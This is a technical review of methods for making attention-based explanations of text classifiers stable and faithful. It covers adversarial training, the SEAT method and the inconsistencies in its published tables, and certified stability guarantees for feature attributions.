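| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each explanation method performs best on the test that most resembles its own procedure. Leave-one-out scores a word by deleting it, Marg by averaging over plausible replacements, and HEDGE by padding the rest of the sentence. Ju and colleagues conclude that such tests measure how similar two methods are, not how faithful either is.

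In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of three standard criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The criteria are infidelity, comprehensiveness (how far the score falls without the selected words) and sufficiency (how well the selected words alone support the prediction).

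The toy classifier can produce such a case. Suppose the three words in the review "good, often superb" have attention scores of 3, 2 and 0 and contributions of 2, 0 and 4, respectively. The classifier then gives "positive" a probability of 0.825. One explanation selects only "good", and another selects only "superb".

| Selected word | Probability without it | Probability from it alone |
|---|---|---|
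| good | 0.617 | 0.881 |
| superb | 0.812 | 0.982 |

"Good" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness because the prediction depends on it more, but "superb" is better by sufficiency because it supports the label better on its own. The attention heat map shades "good" darkest, with 71 percent of the weight, so the map does well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency.

Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight criteria and trace their differences to three choices: what the explanation is supposed to describe about the model, which altered inputs to compare it with, and how to combine the results. They argue that no criterion is correct in general, because the right choices depend on the explanation's purpose, which the word "faithful" doesn't specify. In their main example, US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and official guidance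 says that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Under that rule, the two applicants on either side of the 3-year threshold should get different reasons. Smoothing the notices so that neighbouring applicants get matching reasons would make them more stable but less accurate.

### The demand that survives

To justify requiring stability, we first need to decide what the explanation is for and which behaviour of the classifier it should describe. The explanation should then change about as much as that behaviour does. If a developer uses a heat map to show which words the prediction depends on, they can use the erasure formula to check this for any pair of nearby inputs. In "clever and brilliant", the weights and the effects of erasing the words shifted together, so the change in the heat map was justified.

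The result is different if all three words contribute +4 to the logit, as might happen when the encoder has spread the same information over every hidden state. The logit is then 4 whatever the weights are, and erasing any one word leaves it at 4. A perturbation that raises the weight of "clever" from 0.446 to 0.856 changes the heat map but not what the label depends on. In this case, the instability does count against the heat map as an explanation of the label, even though the map shows the weights correctly.

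A separate requirement applies to the classifier. Its output and its reliance on each word should change only slightly when an embedding moves too little to reach another word, because no difference between real texts could justify a larger change. This requirement is local. Subhash and colleagues report that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought a single limit for all inputs might be undesirable because it would reduce fidelity. Attention weights are part of the classifier, so a developer who wants them to meet this requirement has to train or design the classifier differently rather than switch to a better explanation method.

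## What training for stability achieves

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a classifier more stable. Each training step searches for a small perturbation that raises the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), then adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower the loss both with and without the perturbation. Researchers have added the perturbation to the embeddings, the attention scores and the attention weights, and what becomes more stable depends on where it is added.

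### Perturbing the embeddings

Miyato and colleagues take these steps for each batch of training texts:

1. Normalise the embeddings and randomly set some of their components to zero, a standard precaution against overfitting called dropout.
2. Classify the texts and take one step of length $\epsilon$ against the gradient of the correct label's log-probability, which gives the perturbation $r$ of the embeddings $s$.
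3. Classify the perturbed texts and add their loss to the ordinary loss:

$$-\log p(y \mid s) - \log p(y \mid s + r)$$

4. Update the parameters to reduce the sum, treating $r$ as a constant.

A variant called virtual adversarial training penalises the KL divergence between the classifier's outputs for the original and perturbed texts. It doesn't require the correct label, so it can also use unlabelled texts. At the original text, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. The program therefore adds a small random vector before taking the gradient.

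Sato and colleagues reran both methods and added versions whose perturbations point towards real words. The table gives the percentage of test texts the classifiers got wrong, for full film reviews and short review snippets.

| Training | Reviews (Miyato) | Reviews (Sato) | Snippets (Miyato) | Snippets (Sato) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.39 | 7.05 | 17.9 | 17.36 |
| Adversarial | 6.21 | 6.12 | 16.8 | 15.84 |
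| Virtual adversarial | 5.91 | 5.69 | 19.1 | 14.26 |
| Adversarial, towards real words | – | 6.08 | – | 14.24 |
| Virtual adversarial, towards real words | – | 5.66 | – | 14.12 |

Adversarial training improved accuracy in both studies. The drop in error rate from 7.39 to 6.21 percent means about 295 fewer errors on 25,000 test reviews. Random noise of a similar kind lowered the error rate only to 7.20 percent, as we'd expect if random vectors are nearly at right angles to the gradient.

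Virtual adversarial training on snippets made Miyato and colleagues' classifier worse but Sato and colleagues' much better. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the loss on millions of unlabelled texts outweighed the loss on fewer than 10,000 labelled ones, so the classifier learned to make stable predictions rather than correct ones. Sato and colleagues used accuracy on held-out texts to decide when to stop training, which may have prevented this.

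Restricting the perturbations to point toward real words made almost no difference on full reviews, where the error rates of 6.12 and 6.08 percent differ by 10 reviews. It helped more on the snippets. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia pages sorted by category, it raised the error from 0.92 to 0.99 percent, slightly worse than the 0.94 percent from ordinary training. Sato and colleagues had expected the restriction to reduce accuracy on every dataset, and they present the method mainly as a way to get readable perturbations.

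Adversarial training also changes the embedding table. In Miyato and colleagues' ordinary classifier, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", and after adversarial training it was the nineteenth. Training with random noise hardly separated the two words. Adversarial training pushes apart words that favour different labels, which partly addresses the concern that a perturbation large enough to reach a synonym will also reach an antonym.

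Neither study could test whether the attention heat map became steadier, because both used classifiers that compute the label from the last hidden state and have no attention layer.

### Perturbing the attention scores

Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, moved the perturbation to the attention layer. They reasoned that attention matters more than the embeddings for finding the significant words in a text. Their first method, Attention AT, computes the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the attention scores $s$, before the softmax, and takes one step:

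$$r = \epsilon \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_{s}\, \mathcal{L}(s), \qquad s_{\text{adv}} = s + r$$

Training then minimises the loss with the original scores plus the loss with the perturbed ones.

If "positive" is the correct label for "dull but brilliant" and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the step raises the score of "dull" from 2.0 to 2.07, lowers that of "brilliant" from 2.1 to 2.03, and barely changes that of "but". The logit falls from 0.19 to −0.08, so the prediction becomes negative. To keep it positive, training has to widen the gap between the two scores or make the words' contributions less opposed. A wider gap would produce sharper attention, and Kitada and Iyatomi did find that Attention AT tended to concentrate the weight on a few words.

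Their second method, Attention iAT, borrows Sato and colleagues' idea of restricting the direction. For each token $t$ it lists the differences between that token's score and all the others, rescales the list to length 1, and perturbs the score by a weighted sum of the result:

$$d_{t,k} = s_t - s_k, \qquad \tilde{d}_t = \frac{d_t}{\lVert d_t \rVert_2}, \qquad r_t = a_t \cdot \tilde{d}_t$$

The gradient determines the weights $a_t$. Kitada and Iyatomi argue that the rescaling amplifies small differences in attention and so makes the training more effective.

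The formulas don't seem to support that. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $a_t$ is $g_t \tilde{d}_t$, and $\tilde{d}_t$ has length 1. If the weights start at 0, a step of total length $\epsilon$ gives

$$r_t = \epsilon \frac{g_t}{\lVert g \rVert_2}\, \tilde{d}_t \cdot \tilde{d}_t = \epsilon \frac{g_t}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

which is the same perturbation as in Attention AT. An embedding can move in hundreds of directions, so restricting them matters, but a score is a single number that can only go up or down. The differences between the two methods' results may come from weights that didn't start at 0, from separate tuning of $\epsilon$, or from code that departs from the formulas.

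The table shows results for BiLSTM classifiers on three datasets. F1 combines the precision and recall of the labels, and "agreement" is Pearson's correlation between the attention weights and gradient-based importance scores.

| Perturbation in training | SST: F1 | SST: agreement | IMDB: F1 | IMDB: agreement | AG News: F1 | AG News: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.27 | 0.652 | 88.77 | 0.788 | 95.27 | 0.822 |
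| Embeddings, worst-case | 79.61 | 0.647 | 89.65 | 0.838 | 95.59 | 0.813 |
| Scores, random | 81.90 | 0.531 | 89.79 | 0.628 | 96.08 | 0.792 |
| Scores, Attention AT | 81.72 | 0.852 | 90.00 | 0.819 | 96.12 | 0.835 |
| Scores, Attention iAT | 82.20 | 0.876 | 90.21 | 0.861 | 96.19 | 0.891 |

Adding random noise to the attention scores gave most of the gain in F1, and on SST it did slightly better than Attention AT. The number of dimensions may explain why the opposite happened with embeddings. An average SST sentence has 18 scores, so a random vector typically has about 24 percent of its length along the gradient. For a 239-word review with 256 numbers per embedding, the figure is 0.4 percent.

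The direction of the perturbation matters more for agreement between attention and gradients. Attention iAT raised this agreement on all three datasets, while random noise lowered it. This is some evidence that Attention iAT made the attention heat map a better guide to what the classifier responds to, although the training also changed the gradients used for comparison.

Kitada and Iyatomi call the trained classifiers robust, but they didn't measure how attention responds to embedding noise. They varied the perturbation radius used in training from 0 to 30 and measured accuracy on unperturbed texts. At large radii, accuracy fell when they trained with perturbed embeddings but stayed nearly constant when they trained with perturbed attention scores, possibly because the scores aren't normalised, so training can widen the gaps between them until the perturbation has little effect. They left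 BERT for future work.

### SEAT's three conditions

Hu and colleagues object that these methods put no limit on how far the trained attention may drift from the original, so it may no longer explain anything. Their own method is SEAT (stable and explainable attention). It starts from an ordinary classifier with attention weights $\alpha$ and looks for replacement weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ that meet three conditions for every text $x$:

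1. The output $y$ stays close to the ordinary classifier's: $D(y(x, \tilde{\alpha}),\, y(x, \alpha)) \le \gamma$.
2. The most heavily weighted tokens are mostly the same: $V_k(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \ge \beta$.
3. Perturbing the replacement weights barely changes the output: $D(y(x, \tilde{\alpha}),\, y(x, \tilde{\alpha} + \delta)) \le \kappa$ for every $\delta$ with $\lVert \delta \rVert \le R$.

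$D$ is a measure of the difference between outputs, and $V_k$ is the top-$k$ overlap. The overlap changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Hu and colleagues replace it with the average difference in weight over the top tokens of each distribution:

$$\mathcal{L}_k = \frac{1}{2k}\left(\sum_{t \in T_k(\alpha)} |\alpha_t - \tilde{\alpha}_t| + \sum_{t \in T_k(\tilde{\alpha})} |\alpha_t - \tilde{\alpha}_t|\right)$$

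The training objective adds the three parts together:

$$\min_{\tilde{\alpha}}\; \mathrm{E}_x\left[ D(y(x, \tilde{\alpha}), y(x, \alpha)) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_k + \lambda_1 \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le R} D(y(x, \tilde{\alpha}), y(x, \tilde{\alpha} + \delta)) \right]$$

The algorithm alternates between finding a damaging $\delta$ and updating $\tilde{\alpha}$. It first takes several gradient steps on $\delta$ with $\tilde{\alpha}$ fixed, pulling $\delta$ back whenever it leaves the radius. It then holds $\delta$ fixed and takes one gradient step on $\tilde{\alpha}$ to reduce the whole objective. The search for $\delta$ averages the gradient over a batch, so all the texts in the batch share one perturbation. This is a weaker test than the third condition, which covers the worst perturbation for each text.

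In the experiments, $k$ is 7, $\lambda_1$ is 1 and $\lambda_2$ is 1,000. If the two distributions have the same top seven tokens and each weight differs by 0.01, $\mathcal{L}_k$ is 0.01 and adds 10 to the objective, whereas the cross-entropy loss of a 50/50 prediction is 0.69. The objective therefore mostly rewards copying the ordinary attention.

### Stability to changes in attention, not changes in embeddings

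The third condition perturbs the attention weights rather than the embeddings. Hu and colleagues argue that embedding noise, word swaps and new random seeds all change the attention, so an output that is stable under any change in attention is stable under all three.

But the condition limits only how strongly the output depends on the attention. A heat map becomes unstable when small changes in the embeddings move the attention a lot, and the condition doesn't limit that movement. It also doesn't limit how much embedding noise changes each token's contribution to the logit.

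In a classifier with one attention layer, perturbing the weights by $\delta$ shifts the logit by

$$\Delta z = \sum_t \delta_t\, c_t$$

where $c_t$ is token $t$'s contribution. The largest possible shift is $R\,\lVert c \rVert_2$, or 0.28 for "dull but brilliant" with $R = 0.05$. The replacement weights don't appear in this formula. If training changes only those weights, as the objective is written, it can reduce the third term only by making predictions more confident, because a confident output reacts less to the same shift in the logit. If training also updates the encoder, it can make the contributions smaller or more alike.

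Hu and colleagues describe the ideal as an unlimited radius with no change in the output. If $\delta$ can be any vector, this requires every contribution to be 0, so the classifier gives every text the same probability. If the perturbed weights must still sum to 1, every token must contribute the same amount, and the attention weights have no effect on the label. SEAT thus trains for a property that Jain and Wallace treated as evidence against attention as an explanation, namely that very different weights can give the same output. The first condition and a finite radius prevent the classifier from reaching the extreme, but the more fully it meets the third condition, the less its heat map explains its label.

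According to the abstract of the published conference version, perturbations will change neither the attention nor the prediction much, but that version's formal definition still covers only the prediction.

### "This film is just plain horrible"

Hu and colleagues illustrate the methods with BERT classifiers and the sentence "This film is just plain horrible". Every classifier labelled it negative with 99.9 percent probability. They then added noise to the embeddings with $\delta = 0.002$, which can be interpreted in two ways. The fourth column below gives the TVD calculated from the printed probabilities, and the last column gives the TVD they report.

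| Training | JSD of attention | Label after noise | TVD by the formula | TVD as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.024 | positive, 99.9% | 0.998 | 2.321 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 0.078 | negative, 97.9% | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| Perturbed attention | 0.016 | positive, 67.9% | 0.678 | 0.237 |
| SEAT | 0.0000004 | negative, 97.9% | 0.020 | 0.001 |

Only SEAT kept both the attention and the predicted label stable under perturbation. With embedding training, the label stayed the same, but the attention moved more than three times as far as in the ordinary classifier. The attention moved less with attention training, but the label changed.

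The next table gives averages for BERT on two of the four datasets, with a smaller $\delta$ of 0.001. Hu and colleagues reimplemented all the competing methods. They describe the attention methods as perturbing the weights, whereas Kitada and Iyatomi perturb the scores.

| Training | SST: JSD | SST: TVD | SST: F1 | Rotten Tomatoes: JSD | Rotten Tomatoes: TVD | Rotten Tomatoes: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
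| Ordinary | 0.005 | 2.605 | 0.912 | 0.010 | 2.500 | 0.845 |
| Embeddings, worst-case | 0.267 | 0.055 | 0.900 | 0.510 | 0.036 | 0.826 |
| Embeddings, towards real words | 0.241 | 0.054 | 0.895 | 0.480 | 0.049 | 0.844 |
| Attention, random | 0.086 | 0.127 | 0.893 | 0.078 | 0.142 | 0.817 |
| Attention AT | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.907 | 0.041 | 0.189 | 0.818 |
| Attention iAT | 0.129 | 0.200 | 0.915 | 0.108 | 0.183 | 0.831 |
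| SEAT | 0.0000003 | 0.036 | 0.907 | 0.00000002 | 0.003 | 0.841 |

Across three kinds of classifier and four datasets, embedding training made the predictions move less under noise in all 12 combinations, but made the attention move more in 10 of them. This may be because the training loss depends only on the outputs, so when tokens make similar contributions, attention weight can shift between them without increasing the loss. On Rotten Tomatoes, the attention's Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) was 0.510, nearly three-quarters of the maximum, so the noise moved most of the attention to different tokens.

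The example is misleading about attention training. Under embedding noise, attention shifted more with Attention AT than with ordinary training in 9 of the 12 combinations, and less in only 2. On this evidence, training on perturbed attention doesn't reliably make attention more stable under embedding noise.

### Errors in the SEAT tables

The published numbers contain several errors and contradictions, which limit how much anyone can conclude from them. TVD can't exceed 1 by Hu and colleagues' definition, yet their tables contain values up to 28.47. No single unit, such as percentages, can explain the values in the example, because the classifiers with embedding training and with SEAT have the same probabilities before and after the noise, but their reported TVDs differ by a factor of 40.

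The ordinary classifier's TVD also hardly depends on the amount of noise. For BERT on SST, it is 2.605 at $\delta = 0.001$ and 2.680 at $\delta = 0.05$. This fifty-fold increase in $\delta$ makes the noise vector at least seven times as long, so the predictions should move much further unless they had already moved as far as they could. Alternatively, something else may have changed the output between the runs with and without noise, such as dropout left on during testing. A control with no noise would have shown which explanation was right.

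Hu and colleagues report tests that replaced one, two or three words with close synonyms, but the results appear not to be separate measurements. For all six trained methods, the JSDs are identical to three digits regardless of the number of words replaced. They are also identical to BERT's results for embedding noise at $\delta = 0.05$. Only the ordinary classifier's row changes. The published conference version has the same numbers for one replaced word. These results therefore can't support the claim that SEAT resists synonym swaps, or that training on embedding perturbations protects a classifier against randomly chosen synonyms.

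Hu and colleagues also tested SEAT with parts of the objective removed, to see how each part affected the results. For the BiLSTM on SST, the version with only the stability term has a JSD of 0.033, a TVD of 1.214 and an F1 of 0.802. In the main results, the rival method that perturbs embeddings has the same three scores under the same noise. The version with only the overlap term has the same scores as Attention AT. Complete SEAT has a JSD of 0.028 in this comparison and 0.00000016 in the main results. For the ordinary BERT classifier, the corresponding JSDs are 0.140 and 0.004.

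SEAT's near-zero JSDs are hard to understand even without these contradictions. A JSD of $10^{-8}$ means a typical weight changed by about 0.03 percent of its value. Two of the reported JSDs are slightly negative, which is impossible and suggests rounding error, so the attention did not measurably change in these cases. Uniform attention would be this stable, but Hu and colleagues report that SEAT shares up to 93 percent of its top tokens with the ordinary attention.

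If SEAT copies the ordinary attention that closely on every text, it should react to noise in much the same way. The program may have optimised a set of weights for each text and kept them when the embeddings changed, which would explain any difference. The algorithm does update the weights directly, and Hu and colleagues don't explain how the program computes them for a perturbed text.

### Is SEAT's attention more faithful?

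Hu and colleagues conclude that SEAT is a more faithful explanation because it does best on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and sensitivity. For BERT on SST, comprehensiveness rises from 0.003 to 0.497, so removing SEAT's top words lowers the label's score much more than removing ordinary attention's top words does. If the two heat maps highlight nearly the same words, that difference must come mostly from changes in the rest of the classifier, or from an error. Some comprehensiveness scores for the recurrent network are around 6, although comprehensiveness is a difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1.

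SEAT also lowers the sensitivity score, on SST from 0.009 to 0.004 for BERT and from 0.090 to 0.076 for the recurrent network. Taken at face value, this means that less worst-case noise on the top tokens is enough to flip SEAT's label, which seems to conflict with the claim, based on tests with random noise, that SEAT makes predictions more stable. The lower score could also mean that SEAT picks out more influential words, and the two explanations can't be separated without scores for random tokens.

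### The cost in accuracy

SEAT's F1 was higher than the ordinary classifier's in 7 of the 12 combinations, equal in 1 and lower in 4, and the largest loss was 0.008. This supports the claim of almost no loss, but most differences between methods are smaller than the variation between copies of one method. The ordinary recurrent network's F1 on SST ranges from 0.767 to 0.814 across the tables, although it is always measured on the same unperturbed test texts. Hu and colleagues also used the test texts to decide when to stop training, which tends to inflate the scores.

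Adversarial training on embeddings lowered F1 in 9 of the 12 combinations in their experiments, but it raised accuracy for Miyato and colleagues, Sato and colleagues, and Kitada and Iyatomi, each using their own implementation. Miyato and colleagues tuned the radius for each dataset on held-out texts, and a badly chosen radius might explain the losses. Given the three groups' gains, the method probably doesn't lower accuracy when it is tuned well.

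### Later work on stable attention

No one appears to have independently replicated the SEAT results. In *Towards stable and explainable attention mechanisms*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) add a second definition, SEAT++, meant to make the explanation itself more stable against perturbations, which the original third condition did not cover. They report that SEAT and SEAT++ are both more stable than rival methods on recurrent networks and BERT, again with almost no loss of accuracy.

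Attention may be harder to stabilize than other kinds of explanation. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, show that ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent can make explanations more robust with almost no extra computation and no special term in the loss. They also prove that this gain often does not carry over to explanations based on softmax attention, because the softmax constrains the entropy of the weights (how evenly they are spread). Replacing the softmax with kernel-based attention, which compares tokens using a different similarity function, restored the gain in transformers.

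This makes it less likely that a smoother classifier will automatically have a more stable heat map. It also agrees with Hu and colleagues' tables, where embedding training made predictions more stable but attention less stable. A developer who wants stable attention may have to change the attention layer as well as the training.

Any such method would also need a test on real changes to the text. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) compares the explanations of three transformers on original and paraphrased film reviews. On SST-2, paraphrasing lowered the stability score from 0.110 to 0.095 for BERT and from 0.200 to 0.179 for RoBERTa. The distribution of scores shifted down even when the label stayed the same. DistilBERT scored 0.006 on the original texts, so the choice of model affected the score far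 more than paraphrasing did.

### Certified explanations

In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) treat an explanation as a selection of words and call it "hard stable" at radius $r$ if the prediction from those words stays the same whenever up to $r$ more are added. Like most available guarantees for explanations of text classifiers, this one does not concern whether the heat map stays steady.

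To prove this, they smooth the classifier by averaging its output over many copies of the text in which each word is kept with probability $\lambda$, so the proof applies only to the smoothed classifier. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, point out that stronger smoothing gives larger certified radii but makes it harder for the classifier to tell labels apart.

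Jin and colleagues propose "soft stability" instead, which is the share of possible additions that leave the prediction unchanged. If an explanation leaves out five words, there are 16 ways to add at most two of them, including adding none. If the prediction holds for 12 of these, the stability rate is 0.75, although hard stability fails. For longer texts they estimate the rate from random samples, and

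$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples are enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability $1 - \delta$. An error of at most 0.1 with 90 percent confidence takes 150 samples, however long the text is. This works with any classifier and needs no smoothing, but the guarantee is statistical, so a rare harmful addition can escape it.

Jin and colleagues also find that mild smoothing can raise the stability rate with only a small loss of accuracy. In their theory, smoothing multiplies the gap between the guaranteed rate and 1 by $\lambda$, the fraction of words kept. Keeping 80 percent of the words would raise a guaranteed rate of 0.75 to 0.80.

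Neither kind of guarantee covers whether an attention heat map stays the same when the embeddings change. An explanation that selects every word is also perfectly stable by these definitions, since no words are left to add.

For images, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies the heat map itself against changes to the image, treating the map as a set of pixel labels. *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2023) comes closer to SEAT's goal because it certifies both the prediction and the top-$k$ attention indices. It adds Gaussian noise to the image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a network trained to clean up noisy images), and computes the attention from the result.

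Both methods rest on randomised smoothing. For Gaussian noise, a 2019 theorem by Cohen and colleagues guarantees the smoothed classifier's label within the radius

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two most likely labels over the noisy copies, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

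Word embeddings make this difficult. A common word in BERT lies about 0.77 from its nearest neighbours. If the top label wins on 90 percent of the noisy copies and the runner-up on the other 10 percent, a radius of 0.77 requires $\sigma = 0.60$. Over 768 components, that noise has a length of about 17, compared with 0.95 for the embedding. Even if the top label won on 99.9 percent of the copies, the noise would have to be seven times as long as the embedding. The classifier would have to get the label right, and keep its attention on the same words, when its input was almost entirely noise.
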